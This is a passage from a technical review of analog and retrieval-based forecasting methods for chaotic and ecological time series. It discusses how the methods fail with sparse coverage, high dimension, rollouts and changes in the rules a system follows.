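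Over 20,000 test states, the restriction to the main directions prevented large errors but ruled out very precise estimates, because it discards part of the slope matrix. The variable-by-variable method was better on average, but it also produced very precise estimates less often than the full regression did.

More neighbours do not always help. The attractor of the three-variable Lorenz-63 system is almost flat, with a dimension of about 2.06. Platzer and colleagues used 40 neighbours there and still got poor slope matrices wherever the neighbours lay close to a plane. The errors rose with the condition number, which is the neighbours' spread in their widest direction divided by their spread in the narrowest (100 for the rectangle above). Within the plane, the estimated slopes were much more precise.

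Platzer and colleagues note that forecasts on Lorenz-63 can still be accurate, because the query lies on the same thin sheet as its neighbours and the missing slope hardly matters. If a query leaves the sheet, its forecast depends on that slope.

Another remedy is ridge regression, which Platzer and colleagues suggest but do not test. It adds a penalty $\lambda$ that shrinks the slope. For a single variable,

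$$S_\lambda = \frac{\sum_i w_i\,(x_i - \bar{x})(y_i - \bar{y})}{\sum_i w_i\,(x_i - \bar{x})^2 + \lambda}$$

In the running example, a penalty of $\lambda = 1/3$ lowers the slope from 1.1 to 0.73 and the forecast at 15 from 16.5 to 14.3. The lower forecast is 2.2 too low if growth continues and 3.3 too high if it stops. A larger penalty moves the forecast further towards the constant operator's 9.9.

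With several variables, ridge regression shrinks the slope most in the directions where the neighbours vary least, so the forecast falls back on the plain average there. Applying the same penalty to a regression of the *changes* $y_i - x_i$ makes the incremental operator the fallback instead. Both versions reduce the noise, but the user still has to choose what to assume where the neighbours give no information.

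The S-map is also a locally linear operator. In its usual form, every stored state gets the weight $e^{-\theta d_i/\bar{d}}$, where $d_i$ is the distance from the query to that state, $\bar{d}$ is the average of these distances, and $\theta$ sets how local the fit is. As the query moves away from the data, every ratio $d_i/\bar{d}$ approaches 1, so the weights become equal and the S-map becomes an ordinary linear regression on the whole catalogue. If successors rise steeply through most of the record and level off near the top, a query far beyond the top gets the steep average slope, even though the nearest data are flat.

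### Differences, trends and normalised windows

Forecasters can make the same assumptions earlier, in how they describe a state. With differencing, which Edwards and colleagues used for salmon, the forecaster predicts the next change and adds it to the present level. If the neighbours are the states with the closest levels, this is the same as the incremental operator. RAFT does much the same with whole windows by subtracting each window's last value.

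The hull bound then applies to the changes. The largest recorded change in the running example is 1, so an average of past changes cannot forecast more than 16 for a query of 15. An average of past ratios does better, giving 16.5, because every stored successor is 1.1 times its state. If growth stops at 11, however, this forecast is as wrong as the linear operator's.

Detrending fits a line through the series over time, forecasts the deviations from that line and adds the line back. A memory-based forecaster can then predict levels that a lake rising two centimetres a year has never reached. The forecasts will be good as long as the lake keeps rising at that rate.

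Per-window normalisation subtracts each window's mean, divides by its standard deviation, and reverses both steps after the forecast. This lets a large event match a small one of the same shape. It works if what happens next depends only on the shape. If level or scale also matters, the forecaster can't detect this from the normalised windows, because both have been removed. For example, a reservoir rising from 2 to 3 metres looks identical to one rising from 9 to 10 metres after normalisation, even if the spillway is at 10 metres.

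### Large ecological events built from small ones

Bray, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Forecasting unprecedented ecological fluctuations*, rescale whole events and add the results to the catalogue. They worked with three ecosystems:

- plankton from the Baltic Sea, which researchers kept in a laboratory tank for about eight years and measured twice a week
- barnacles, algae and mussels on a New Zealand shore, with 20 years of monthly records of how much rock each covered
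- Harvard Forest, where instruments have recorded the exchange of carbon with the air every half hour since 1991

They removed a linear trend from the forest series to separate its fluctuations from long-term shifts in productivity.

Bray and colleagues define an event as a stretch of time, of duration $T$, during which a series stays above a baseline, usually its mean. The event's size is the area between the series and the baseline. Average size grew roughly as $T^{3/2}$ in all three ecosystems, so an event four times as long is about eight times as large, and twice as high on average. After they rescaled every event to the same duration and size, the average shape was also similar across the ecosystems.

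These regularities let them construct events larger than any in the training data. They estimate one number from the recorded events, the size $b$ of an event of unit duration. They then stretch a standard shape $Y$, which has an average height of 1, to any duration they like:

$$X_T(t) = b\,T^{1/2}\;Y(t/T)$$

The constructed series supply synthetic transitions, so an S-map, here fitted only to the nearest neighbours, can find close neighbours for a query far above any recorded value. The version for field data uses neighbours from both the real and the synthetic transitions, gives each group half the total weight, and weights closer neighbours more heavily within each group.

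In simulations, forecasts from synthetic transitions had almost the same small error however short the training series was, whereas forecasts from the raw series got worse as the series got shorter. The advantage disappeared when the simulated population had a strong pull back to equilibrium, which makes extreme events rare. These tests favour the method because the same model generated the test data and supplied the standard shape.

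The field test is more informative. Bray and colleagues cut each series into short segments, ten measurements long for the plankton and the shore species and one day long for the forest. They took the half of the segments with the smallest average magnitudes and used each as a separate training set. From each one, they forecast the largest 5% of points outside the training data, one measurement ahead for the plankton and shore species and two hours ahead for the forest.

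Adding synthetic events significantly reduced the mean relative error across species and communities. It also fell for barnacles and a group of predatory plankton, both of which had too few events to establish the scaling laws. Bray and colleagues show the errors as box plots without giving percentage reductions, so it is clearer that the errors fell than by how much.

The ordinary S-map was unlikely to do well in this comparison. If each state combines three successive values, a segment of ten measurements contains only about seven transitions. The S-map also used two neighbours to fit three coefficients, so infinitely many sets of coefficients fit the neighbours exactly, and the forecast depends on which set the software returns. Synthetic neighbours give the regression more points, which may help even where the scaling law is wrong. The field test did not include the incremental operator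 or the forecast that nothing will change, although both can reach values above the training data.

A further simulation fits this explanation. Bray and colleagues strengthened the seasonal forcing in a model of the barnacle population until the model became chaotic. Its event sizes did not follow a power law, but synthetic events still improved the forecasts, and they helped more as the model became more chaotic. Bray and colleagues interpret this as a sign that the method is useful outside the conditions it assumes.

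Ecologists call these conditions near-neutral dynamics, in which random shocks outweigh the interactions between species. Theory for this case gives the exponent 3/2 and relates it to two others. If the frequency of events falls as $T^{-\alpha}$ with duration $T$ and as $S^{-\tau}$ with size $S$, average size should grow as $T^{(\alpha-1)/(\tau-1)}$. The forest data gave $\alpha = 1.53$ and $\tau = 1.25$, which would make the exponent 2.1, but Bray and colleagues got about 3/2 when they fitted average event sizes directly. The difference matters for extrapolation because an event ten times as long as a recorded one would be about three times as high with an exponent of 3/2, and about thirteen times as high with 2.1.

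The scaling law also sets no upper limit on population size, whereas food and space limit real populations. Barnacles, for example, cannot cover more than all of the rock. Bray and colleagues acknowledge that their method ignores this carrying capacity, which is hard to estimate from short records, and that this could cause errors where the capacity is small. They saw no such errors in their field data, but every test point came from an existing record, so the test could not include an event larger than any already recorded in these ecosystems.

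## How coverage runs out with dimension and forecast length

Bray and colleagues constructed large events because their training segments contained none. A longer record might have contained some, but the length needed depends on the dimension of the set of states the system visits. Long forecasts need an even longer record. A rollout can also get stuck among the stored states while the real system moves on.

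### The price of a closer neighbour

One hundred stored states spaced evenly along a line one unit long lie about 0.01 apart. The same 100 states spread evenly over a unit square form a ten-by-ten grid and lie about 0.1 apart. In a ten-dimensional cube, a grid with only two states along each side requires 1,024 states.

The general rule comes from counting. Write $d$, without a subscript, for the dimension of the set on which the states lie. Around a query inside this set, the share of states within a small distance $r$ grows as $r^d$, just as a disc of twice the radius has four times the area. A catalogue of $n$ states therefore has about $c\,n\,r^d$ of them within that distance, where $c$ is larger in places that the system visits more often. The nearest stored state lies roughly where this number reaches 1:

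$$r_1 \approx (c\,n)^{-1/d}$$

In $d$ dimensions, halving the distance from a query to its nearest stored state takes $2^d$ times as many stored states, which is 4 times as many for $d = 2$ and 1,024 times as many for $d = 10$. In Chen and Shah's bound, the probability $P$ that a new state lands close enough to the query is about $c\,(h^*)^d$, so it becomes tiny in high dimensions even if the critical distance $h^*$ is not very short.

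The number of recorded variables can be much larger than $d$. In *Probability Distributions for Analog-To-Target Distances* (2021), Platzer, Yiou and colleagues estimate a dimension of about 8 for a 12-variable version of Lorenz-96 and about 12 for a 20-variable one. Observing less of the system can also lower the dimension. When they used only the first coordinate of Lorenz-63, the dimension fell from about 2 to about 1. Close matches are then easier to find but less reliable, like matches between single maps of the North Pacific.

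### Mediocre analogs and a wait of 10³⁰ years

Lorenz ran into this problem in his first search for analogs in 1969. He described the atmosphere by the heights of three pressure surfaces at about 1,000 grid points over the Northern Hemisphere. In five years of twice-daily maps, he found "numerous mediocre analogues but no truly good ones".

*An Analytic Study of the Predictability*, a thesis that Lorenz supervised, reports the same result for a laboratory flow. It compares 100 photographs of the motion at the fluid's surface, which make 4,950 pairs. Rotating the photographs to get more pairs produced no more good matches. The smallest differences in the data took 6.6 laboratory "days" to double. Extrapolating to very small differences, for which no pairs were close enough, gave a doubling time of 1.7 days.

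Van Den Dool (1994), in *Searching for analogues, how long must we wait?*, estimated that meteorologists would need about 10³⁰ years of data to find two atmospheric flows that match within observational error over an area as large as the Northern Hemisphere. With 10 to 100 years of data, they can expect good analogs only over small areas, or when matching just two or three degrees of freedom, such as the strengths of the main large-scale patterns.

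The reasoning behind such estimates is short. Let $\alpha$ be the probability that two randomly chosen states agree closely enough in one degree of freedom. If the degrees of freedom are independent, two states agree in all $d$ of them with probability $\alpha^d$. For a 95% chance of at least one match among $n$ independent states, $1 - (1 - \alpha^d)^n$ must reach 0.95, and so

$$n \approx \frac{3}{\alpha^d}$$

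If $\alpha$ is 0.1, three degrees of freedom require 3,000 maps, or about four years of data at two maps a day. Ten require 30 billion maps, or about 41 million years of data. The true figures would be higher because successive maps resemble each other.

A forecaster may accept matches looser than observational error. Doubling the tolerance roughly doubles $\alpha$ and divides the required record by $2^d$. If the flow over the hemisphere had 30 degrees of freedom, this would shorten the record by a factor of a billion, from 10³⁰ years to 10²¹. That is still far too long, so forecasters usually reduce the dimension before they search, by choosing a smaller region or keeping only a few dominant patterns.

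### From the nearest neighbour to the fortieth

Most forecasters average over tens of neighbours, so the distance to the nearest one is only part of the story. Platzer and colleagues derived the full probability distribution of the distance $r_k$ to the $k$-th nearest stored state. They start from the result that the number of stored states within distance $r$ follows a Poisson distribution, the usual distribution for counts of rare, independent events. If the units of distance are chosen so that $c = 1$, its mean is $n r^d$. The $k$-th neighbour lies at distance $r$ when $k - 1$ states are closer and one more is just there, which gives the probability density

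$$p_k(r) = d\,n\,r^{d-1}\,\frac{(n r^d)^{k-1}}{(k-1)!}\,e^{-n r^d}$$

The mean of $r_k$ is approximately $(k/n)^{1/d}$, and its standard deviation is approximately $1/(d\sqrt{k})$ times the mean. The exact formulas give these values for two and ten dimensions:

| | $d = 2$ | $d = 10$ |
|---|---|---|
| Average distance of the 40th neighbour, relative to the nearest | 7.1 | 1.5 |
| Standard deviation of the nearest distance, relative to its mean | 52% | 12% |
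| Chance that the nearest neighbour is closer than half its average distance | 18% | 0.06% |

In ten dimensions, the neighbours all lie at similar distances, and an unusually close one is very rare. Lorenz's many mediocre analogs are what we would expect from the formula. The ratios between distances approach 1, as they do when a query moves far from the data, so simplex projection weights its neighbours almost equally.

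Needing more neighbours also limits the dimension a catalogue can support. If a catalogue of $n$ states can supply one neighbour within a given distance in $d_1$ dimensions, it can supply $k$ neighbours within that distance only in about

$$d_k = d_1\left(1 - \frac{\log k}{\log n}\right)$$

dimensions. Platzer and colleagues give the example of 10,000 states that can provide one good analog in ten dimensions. To get 25 good ones, the user must reduce the dimension to about six.

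They checked the density on Lorenz-63 by drawing 600 random catalogues of each of three sizes and searching each for neighbours of the same state. After they rescaled the distances by $n^{1/d}$ and a fitted factor, the distributions for all three sizes agreed with the formula. The agreement was weaker at some states with slightly higher local dimension, perhaps because the estimate of that dimension used an unsuitable number of neighbours.

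A forecasting test on Lorenz-96 shows more directly how much more data is needed as dimension grows. Platzer and colleagues raised the dimension $d$ from 8 to 12 and kept $n^{1/d}$ at about 3.5, which required a catalogue size $n$ 100 times as large. Forecast errors were then similar. Using more than 25 neighbours worsened short forecasts in the lower-dimensional system, but in the higher-dimensional one any number from 15 to 75 worked about equally well, as expected if the distance to the $k$-th neighbour hardly grows with $k$.

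Real catalogues also contain fewer useful states than their size suggests. Consecutive hourly measurements of a slow system are nearly identical, so Van Den Dool's method counts only roughly independent states. Seasons reduce the number further, because a July map can't serve as a match for a January one. Platzer and Chapron estimate that a search limited to two months on either side of the date needs about 180 years of data to provide the same coverage as 60 years without seasons. The formula doesn't hold under climate change, because its derivation assumes that the system keeps visiting the same states with the same frequencies.

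Coverage varies even within a single attractor. In Platzer and Chapron's noisy version of the wing-shaped Lorenz-63 attractor, stored states were sparser near the edges, and differences between neighbours and query contributed more to the spread of forecasts there. A catalogue that is large enough on average may therefore still be too small for a particular query.

### A test on 135 chaotic systems

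In *Context Parroting*, Zhang and Gilpin (2025) tested how fast forecasts improve as the record grows. Their forecaster takes the most recent values of a series, finds the earlier stretch that most resembles them, and copies what followed. This is a memory-based forecaster with one neighbour and a delay embedding, and it is the limit of the Nadaraya-Watson estimator as the bandwidth goes to zero.

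Zhang and Gilpin's test used 135 simulated chaotic systems with three to six variables. As they lengthened the record, both the distance to the best match and the one-step forecast error fell as a power of the record's length, with the same exponent. The distance rule predicts that this exponent is $1/d$. For $d$ they used the correlation dimension, which measures how fast the number of pairs of points within a given distance grows with that distance.

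Across the systems, the rank correlation between the measured exponent and the inverse of the correlation dimension was about 0.85. Errors generally fell more slowly in systems of higher dimension, as the rule predicts. But a rank correlation compares only the order of the systems, so it does not show that the exponent equals $1/d$. The results support the scaling law for deterministic, low-dimensional systems when each query comes from the same attractor as the record. Van Den Dool's figure for the hemisphere relies on the same kind of law at far higher dimensions, where nobody can collect enough data to test it.

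Noise limits how much a longer record can improve a forecast. A copied successor contains its own noise, so the error stops falling once the neighbours are so close that noise causes most of it. Zhang and Gilpin expect the power law to hold for weakly random systems and leave strongly random ones to future work.

The locally linear operator can make better use of the same catalogue. Without noise, its main error grows with the square of the distance to the neighbours, so it should fall as $n^{-2/d}$. Halving this error in ten dimensions would take 32 times as much data, rather than 1,024 times. The data needed still grows exponentially with dimension, but more slowly.

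### Longer forecasts need closer neighbours

Even the best analog starts some distance away from the query. In a chaotic system, a small gap between two trajectories grows exponentially on average, roughly as $r_1 e^{\lambda t}$ after time $t$. The rate $\lambda$ is the largest Lyapunov exponent, and $1/\lambda$, the time in which the gap grows by a factor of $e$ (about 2.7), is called the Lyapunov time. If a forecast is useful until the gap reaches a size $\Delta$, it lasts for about

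$$t^* \approx \frac{1}{\lambda}\left(\ln \Delta + \frac{\ln (c\,n)}{d}\right)$$

The useful forecast length grows only with the logarithm of the catalogue's size, divided by the dimension. In $d$ dimensions, extending the forecast by one Lyapunov time takes $e^d$ times as much data, or about 7 times as much in two dimensions and 22,000 times in ten. The thesis on laboratory flow cites a doubling time of 2.5 days for small errors in the atmosphere. In a ten-dimensional system with that doubling time, each additional 2.5 days of forecast would require a record 1,024 times as long.

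The formula describes average growth while the gap is small, but over short times the gap can also shrink. Platzer and Chapron simulated the noisy Lorenz-63 system from the neighbours of a query, using the same noise in every simulation. The simulations first drew closer together because the system loses energy.

Noise in the data also reduces how long forecasts stay valid. In Zhang and Gilpin's experiments, copied forecasts stayed valid for about 2.2 Lyapunov times when the noise was 0.1% of the series' standard deviation, and for about 1.0 when it was 10%.

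### Rollouts that stop moving

A forecaster can predict several steps ahead by following the original neighbours for that many steps, or by using a rollout, which finds new neighbours after every step. New neighbours help if the original ones have drifted away from the predicted path. However, a rollout searches for neighbours of its own prediction, which may already be wrong.

Suppose the running example starts at 10 and averages the successors of three neighbours, 8, 9 and 10. The first prediction is 9.9. Its neighbours are also 8, 9 and 10, so every later prediction in the rollout is 9.9 too. The true path climbs to 11, then 12.1, and reaches 25.9 after ten steps.

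The predicted state of 9.9 is 0.1 away from the stored state 10, so a distance check on the predicted states would not flag any step, even though the forecast is 16 too low by the tenth step.

If the catalogue in this example were denser, with stored states every 0.01 from 1 to 10, the rollout would settle at 10.989, almost one unit above the highest stored state, and a distance check could flag it. The check would miss this failure in many real catalogues because they come from one continuous series, in which each successor is also the next stored state. A one-neighbour prediction then lies exactly on a stored state, except perhaps at the end of the record, and an average of several close successors usually lies near a stored state.

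Smoother kernels and starting points farther inside the data only delay the problem. The next table compares the true path with three rollouts, starting at 8.

| Method | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 4 | Later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True path | 8.80 | 9.68 | 10.65 | 11.71 | grows by a tenth per step |
| Three neighbours, average | 8.80 | 9.90 | 9.90 | 9.90 | stays at 9.90 |
| Gaussian kernel, bandwidth 1 | 8.78 | 9.57 | 10.18 | 10.51 | levels off at 10.69 |
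| Three neighbours, incremental | 8.80 | 9.70 | 10.60 | 11.50 | grows by 0.9 per step |

The Gaussian rollout falls behind before it reaches the edge of the data. Write $e_t$ for the error of the predicted state $\hat{x}_t$ at step $t$, $b$ for the local slope, and $\beta(\hat{x}_t)$ for the error that the forecaster makes in one step from the predicted state. Then

$$e_{t+1} \approx b\,e_t + \beta(\hat{x}_t)$$

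Near the upper edge, $\beta$ is negative because most of the neighbours lie below the query. Each step adds a new underestimate, and a slope of 1.1 also increases the old error by a tenth. If the slope were below 1, old errors would fade, and the total error from a steady bias would stay bounded. A rollout is therefore safer in a system that returns to equilibrium than in one that grows or is chaotic.

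A rollout can also get stuck well inside the data. At 2, the neighbours 1, 2 and 3 give the correct prediction of 2.2. But 2.2 has the same three neighbours, so every later prediction is also 2.2. The neighbours don't change because the system's steps there are too small compared with the gaps between stored states. More closely spaced transitions or the incremental operator would fix this.

### Copies that end in repetition

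Copying a single past segment avoids the blurring caused by averaging, and the prediction looks realistic because it is a piece of recorded behaviour. But the copy eventually reaches the end of the record, and the forecaster then has to search again.

When the copy reaches the end of the record, Zhang and Gilpin's method repeats the copied stretch from its start. A new search would give the same result, because the most recent copied values are the ones that formed the original query. The forecast is therefore periodic, with a period equal to the time between the match and the end of the record.

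The same holds for any one-neighbour rollout that always breaks ties in the same way. There are only $n$ stored successors, so after at most $n$ steps the rollout must return to one it has already used, and from then on it repeats the same sequence. An equally weighted average of three neighbours must also eventually repeat, because ten stored transitions have only 120 possible sets of three. The frozen forecast at 9.9 is a cycle of length one.

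A repeating forecast can still have realistic statistics. Zhang and Gilpin copied from records of 512 points to make forecasts of 9,488 points, so each copied stretch appeared at least 18 times. Across the chaotic systems, the fractal dimension of these forecasts correlated at 0.72 with that of the true attractor. For simplex projection, which averages instead of copying, the correlation was 0.34. For both methods, the largest Lyapunov exponent of the forecasts correlated at only about 0.34 with the true one.

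Long copies preserve much of the attractor's shape, which averaging tends to flatten. They also preserve the series' mix of frequencies, and do so better with a longer record. A user who checks only a long forecast's range and rhythm could therefore miss that it is repeating. This check also can't detect that the real system has moved into a new regime, because the copied values still have the old regime's statistics. Zhang and Gilpin note that copying relies on these statistics staying fixed and would need changes to handle a drifting baseline.

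### Looking up the next frame of a video game

Malato and Hautamäki tested averaging and copying in their lookup-based world model for video games. Their encoder gives each frame a normal distribution as well as a vector, and the catalogue stores both. They compared three ways to search it:

- *Rollout* takes the closest stored vector from each recorded playthrough, so the number of neighbours equals the number of recordings.
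- *Replay-L2* takes the closest vectors from all recordings together, using ordinary straight-line distance.
- *Replay-KL* takes the single stored frame whose distribution is most similar, as measured by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, and uses its successor directly.

*Rollout* and *Replay-L2* combine the successors into a new distribution and draw the next vector from it. In long forecasts, *Replay-KL* searches only once and then follows the recording from that point, so it copies a past segment.

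The baseline was PlaNet, a 2019 world model that learns to predict the next state. Malato and Hautamäki chose it because it also uses normal distributions and has fewer parts than its successors. Beating it is little evidence of an advantage over newer world models, such as later versions of Dreamer, which builds on PlaNet. The tests covered five tracks in the racing game SuperTuxKart, two tasks in Minecraft and two Atari games. Each model received the player's future actions and predicted 20 steps ahead from 20 random frames in unseen recordings.

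*Rollout* and *Replay-KL* generally did as well as PlaNet or better, especially over 20 steps. In one SuperTuxKart example, PlaNet's frames stopped making sense after ten steps, while those from *Rollout* and *Replay-KL* remained consistent. *Replay-L2*'s predictions were close to the true frames in the encoded space, but often decoded to incoherent pictures. An average of encoded frames may not decode to a coherent picture, even when it lies close to the encoding of the true frame.

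Copying caused a different kind of error. On a dark SuperTuxKart track where lightning strikes at random, *Replay-KL* predicted a flash that didn't happen. In Minecraft, which has a nearly limitless range of scenes, its predicted sequences were sharp but gradually diverged from the real one. PlaNet's were blurrier, but their overall structure was more accurate. PlaNet predicted the encoded frames better than *Replay-KL* did only on the Minecraft task in which players roam freely.

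Malato and Hautamäki also varied the number of recordings from 5 to 30 on two SuperTuxKart tracks and trained PlaNet on the same recordings. With 30 recordings instead of 5, the average KL divergence of PlaNet's one-step forecasts from the true encoded frames fell from 339 to 169, and its 20-step error fell by 27%. The divergence for *Rollout* fell from 312 to 86, while the divergences for *Replay-L2* and *Replay-KL* hardly changed.

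Malato and Hautamäki explain the lack of change by saying that more data affect an unrestricted search only if the catalogue has no meaningful match yet. Five recordings may cover a short race track well. But the scaling law could also explain the result: if the encoded frames had a dimension of ten, six times as much data would bring the nearest neighbour only about 16% closer. The experiment does not show whether coverage was already good or was improving too slowly to notice.

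The improvement in *Rollout* is also hard to interpret because adding recordings increased both the amount of data and the number of neighbours. Malato and Hautamäki report that PlaNet with 30 recordings still had a higher KL divergence than *Rollout* with five. This result is inconsistent with the figures of 169 and 312 if both describe one-step forecasts.

Filtering neighbours by action reduces coverage further. If a player uses eight actions equally often, a search for transitions with the right action can use only an eighth of the catalogue. Removing the filter significantly reduced the error of *Replay-L2*. *Rollout* improved slightly over one step and stayed about the same over 20. *Replay-KL* did not change over one step, but its error over 20 steps fell significantly. A poor first match does more damage to *Replay-KL*'s longer forecasts because the rest of the sequence follows from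 it.

Malato and Hautamäki consider their method best suited to forecasting without the filter, though they expect more data to reduce the harm the filter does. Without the filter, however, the forecaster can predict only what usually followed similar frames. To compare actions, an agent needs to predict what each one would cause.

Each model also chose 20 actions at a time in SuperTuxKart. *Replay-KL* scored 15.7 on a snowy track, against 5.3 for PlaNet. On the dark track, it scored only 0.3, against 3.1 for PlaNet. The search-based models chose the most common action among the retrieved transitions, so their scores partly measure how well they imitated recorded players.

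Malato and Hautamäki conclude that the method depends on how much of the space of encoded frames the recordings cover, which limits it in games with vast state spaces. They divided this space into sectors and correlated each model's error with the share of sectors covered. The correlation was between −0.64 and −0.67 for the three searches and −0.83 for PlaNet, so the trained model also had lower error where coverage was higher.

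These correlations compare different games and tracks, and a game with few possible scenes is both easier to cover and easier to predict. The test recordings were new, but they came from the same games and tracks as the stored ones. Malato and Hautamäki did not withhold part of a track and then have the models drive through it. The results therefore show how the models perform with more or less data from familiar places, but not which would fail worse in an unfamiliar one.

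## When similar pasts lead to different futures

The failures described so far came from poor coverage. A memory-based forecaster can also fail when the catalogue holds many transitions from states just like the query. This happens when the recorded state leaves out something that affects the outcome, when the system has started to follow a different rule, or when the distance function ignores a difference that matters.

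### Three failures with close neighbours

Suppose a valve controls the running example. The state grows by a tenth per step while the valve is open and shrinks by a tenth while it is closed, but the catalogue records only the state. If the valve was open for half of the stored transitions from 5, half of the successors are 5.5 and half are 4.5. The forecast is their average, 5.0, which is wrong by 0.5 whether the valve is open or closed. A million more transitions would not help, because the forecast would still average over both valve positions. If the valve was open 90% of the time, the forecast is 5.4, with an error of 0.1 when the valve is open and 0.9 when it is closed.

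Recording the valve's position would remove the error. Delay embedding can also work if the valve rarely moves, since a previous value of 4.55 means the state has been growing and one of 5.56 means it has been shrinking. Delay embedding can't help just after someone turns the valve.

Now suppose the valve was open throughout the record and someone closes it for good. A query of 5 has the neighbours 4, 5 and 6, whose successors average 5.5, but the true successor is now 4.5. The nearest neighbour is at distance zero, and every stored transition shows the same growth. New transitions correct the forecast slowly when there are many old ones. If the catalogue holds 100 old transitions at 5 and gains 10 new ones, the average successor is still 5.41.

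Nguyen and colleagues give the example of an exchange rate that begins to float after a long peg. While the peg holds, the rate hardly moves, so the recent window matches many earlier flat windows that were followed by little movement. On the day before the forecast fails, these matches are as close and consistent as they can be.

A rule often seems to change because a missing variable has changed after staying constant throughout the record, as the valve did here. Measuring that variable is not enough, because the catalogue contains only one of its values.

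A poor choice of distance measure can cause the same trouble even if the record contains everything needed. For example, a thermostat might switch a heater off at 21 °C and on again at 17 °C, in a room that warms or cools by 1 °C per step.

| Last three readings | Next reading |
|---|---|
| 17, 18, 19 | 20 |
| 19, 20, 21 | 20 |
| 21, 20, 19 | 18 |

A forecaster that subtracts each window's last value turns both 17, 18, 19 and 19, 20, 21 into −2, −1, 0, so it may forecast 22 after the second window, just as the heater switches off. Pearson correlation has the same weakness because it compares only shapes, and any two windows that rise in a straight line correlate perfectly. Matching on the latest reading alone keeps the level but loses the trend. At 19, such a forecaster averages the two possible next readings, 20 and 18, and predicts no change, which never happens in this room. The three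 raw readings together always determine the next one.

### How retrieval-augmented forecasters work

Like RAFT, other retrieval-augmented forecasters combine a lookup with a trained model, usually in five steps:

1. Store each window of the training series with its future, the stretch of values that followed it.
2. Turn every window, including the most recent one, into a search key, such as its normalised values or a vector from a trained encoder.
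3. Keep the $k$ best matches, leaving out any whose futures were not yet known when the forecast was due.
4. Average their futures.
5. Combine this average with the trained model's own forecast.

If a variable is missing from the windows in step 1, the later steps cannot recover it. Nguyen and colleagues describe systems that fill these gaps by storing news, clinical text or other outside information. Steps 2 and 3 can discard level, scale or trend. After a change of rule, the search may still work perfectly, but step 4 averages futures that no longer apply.

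Step 5 limits the damage only if the trained model does not make the same mistake. A model trained on the same history has also learned the old rule, so its agreement with the retrieved futures is no evidence that either is right.

*Semantics-Enhanced Retrieval-Augmented Time Series Forecasting* (Zhou, Wu and colleagues, 2026) adds a second search to improve the matching. A template describes each window's dates, season, main trend and volatility in words, and a text model finds windows with similar descriptions. A learned gate then weights the retrieved futures against a linear model's forecast. Over seven datasets, the average squared error was 2.56% lower than that of RAFT, which searches by Pearson correlation alone. The descriptions include trend but not level, so they would not separate the thermostat's two rising windows.

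### Electricity use and exchange rates

*Stationarity-Aware Retrieval-Augmented Time Series Forecasting* tests whether more similar pasts have more similar futures. For each test window of 720 time steps, it finds the ten training windows with the highest Pearson correlation. It then correlates the 96 steps after each of these neighbours with the 96 steps after the test window, and averages the results for each rank, from the best match to the tenth best. A rank correlation over the ten averages is 1 if closer matches always have more similar futures on average.

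The rank correlation was 1.000 for Electricity, which records hourly consumption by 321 clients, and 0.285 for Exchange, which records daily exchange rates for eight countries. On Exchange, the retrieved futures had almost no correlation with the true ones. The paper links the difference between the datasets to stationarity, meaning that a series keeps the same statistical properties over time. A standard test classifies 97.2% of the Electricity series as stationary, but only 12.5% of the Exchange series.

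However, a series can be non-stationary even if its rule never changes. A random walk, which adds an unpredictable shock at each step, is one example. Exchange rates behave much like random walks, and if their future movements do not depend on past ones, no search of past movements can identify windows with similar futures. The amount of history also differs between datasets. The training part of Exchange spans about 5,300 days, enough for only seven separate windows of 720 days, so even the best matches may be poor.

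Retrieved futures can also be inaccurate even when the rank correlation is 1.000. On Electricity, SARAF, the forecaster the paper proposes, had a mean squared error of 0.152, compared with 0.163 without retrieval and 1.613 with the retrieved futures alone. Futures with the right shape but the wrong level or scale would produce this result, though the experiment does not isolate the cause.

SARAF gives a bonus to stored windows from the same hour, weekday or month as the query. It also computes one stationarity score for the whole training set, based on how much the mean and standard deviation vary within a window. If the score is low, SARAF chooses a more varied set of neighbours and weights them more evenly. Without this variety, the top ten neighbours can all be overlapping windows from one episode, each shifted by a step. Their futures then seem to agree, but only because they are nearly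 the same data.

To choose varied neighbours, SARAF first collects a larger pool of good matches and keeps the best one. It scores each remaining candidate $i$ by

$$m_i = \lambda\, s_i - (1-\lambda)\max_{j}\big(1 - |s_i - s_j|\big)$$

where $s_i$ is the candidate's similarity to the query, $j$ runs over the neighbours already chosen, and $\lambda$ is smaller for less stationary data. The second term is meant to penalise duplicates, but it compares how well two windows match the query, not how well they match each other. Two windows from quite different episodes count as duplicates if they match the query equally well.

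SARAF then draws neighbours at random with probabilities proportional to $e^{m_i}$. A candidate whose score is 0.1 higher than another's is only about 10% more likely to be chosen, so the draw is nearly even if the pool's scores are close.

Over eight datasets, SARAF's average squared error was 3.85% below RAFT's. More than half of this gain came from Exchange:

| Method | Mean squared error on Exchange |
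|---|---|
| RAFT | 0.449 |
| SARAF without retrieval | 0.411 |
| SARAF with randomly chosen windows | 0.402 |
| SARAF | 0.394 |
| DLinear, a simple linear model | 0.386 |
| SARAF's retrieved futures alone | 0.377 |

Random windows gave about half the improvement of SARAF's search, so much of the benefit did not come from similarity. One possible reason is that unrelated movements average out to almost no movement, and a forecast of no change is hard to beat on a random walk. Removing both the varied selection and the stationarity score raised the error only from 0.394 to 0.399.

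These differences are also small compared with the variation between papers. Zhou and colleagues report an error of 0.465 for DLinear, while another paper reports 0.386 for the same dataset, window length and forecast horizons.

### Correcting forecasts with analogues and past errors

A time-series foundation model is a network trained on series from many fields so that it can forecast a new series without further training. *ECHO* leaves such a model unchanged and corrects its forecasts using historical analogues and the model's own past errors.

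The analogue branch retrieves 20 past windows and, like the incremental operator, adds a weighted average of their later changes to the latest observation. This gives a reference forecast $R$. If the foundation model's forecast is $B$, the corrected forecast is

$$B + g\,(R - B)$$

A small network sets the gate $g$ between 0 and 0.5. With $B = 10$, $R = 14$ and $g = 0.25$, the corrected forecast is 11. The network bases the gate on statistics available before the outcome, including the distances to the neighbours, the disagreement among their futures and the gap between $R$ and $B$.

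The error branch fits a linear map that predicts the foundation model's error from the recent window and the model's forecast. It refits this map as outcomes arrive.

ECHO weights the two corrected forecasts by their past performance. One of its three weighting rules minimises the squared error that a mixture of the two would have had recently. Let $a$ and $e$ be the recent mean squared errors of the analogue branch and the error branch, and $c$ the mean product of their errors. The best weight for the analogue branch is

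$$w = \frac{e - c}{a + e - 2c}$$

limited to the range from 0 to 1. If $a = 4$, $e = 1$ and $c = 0$, the weight is 0.2. If both branches made identical errors, the denominator is zero and every weight is equally good, because no mixture can remove an error that both share.

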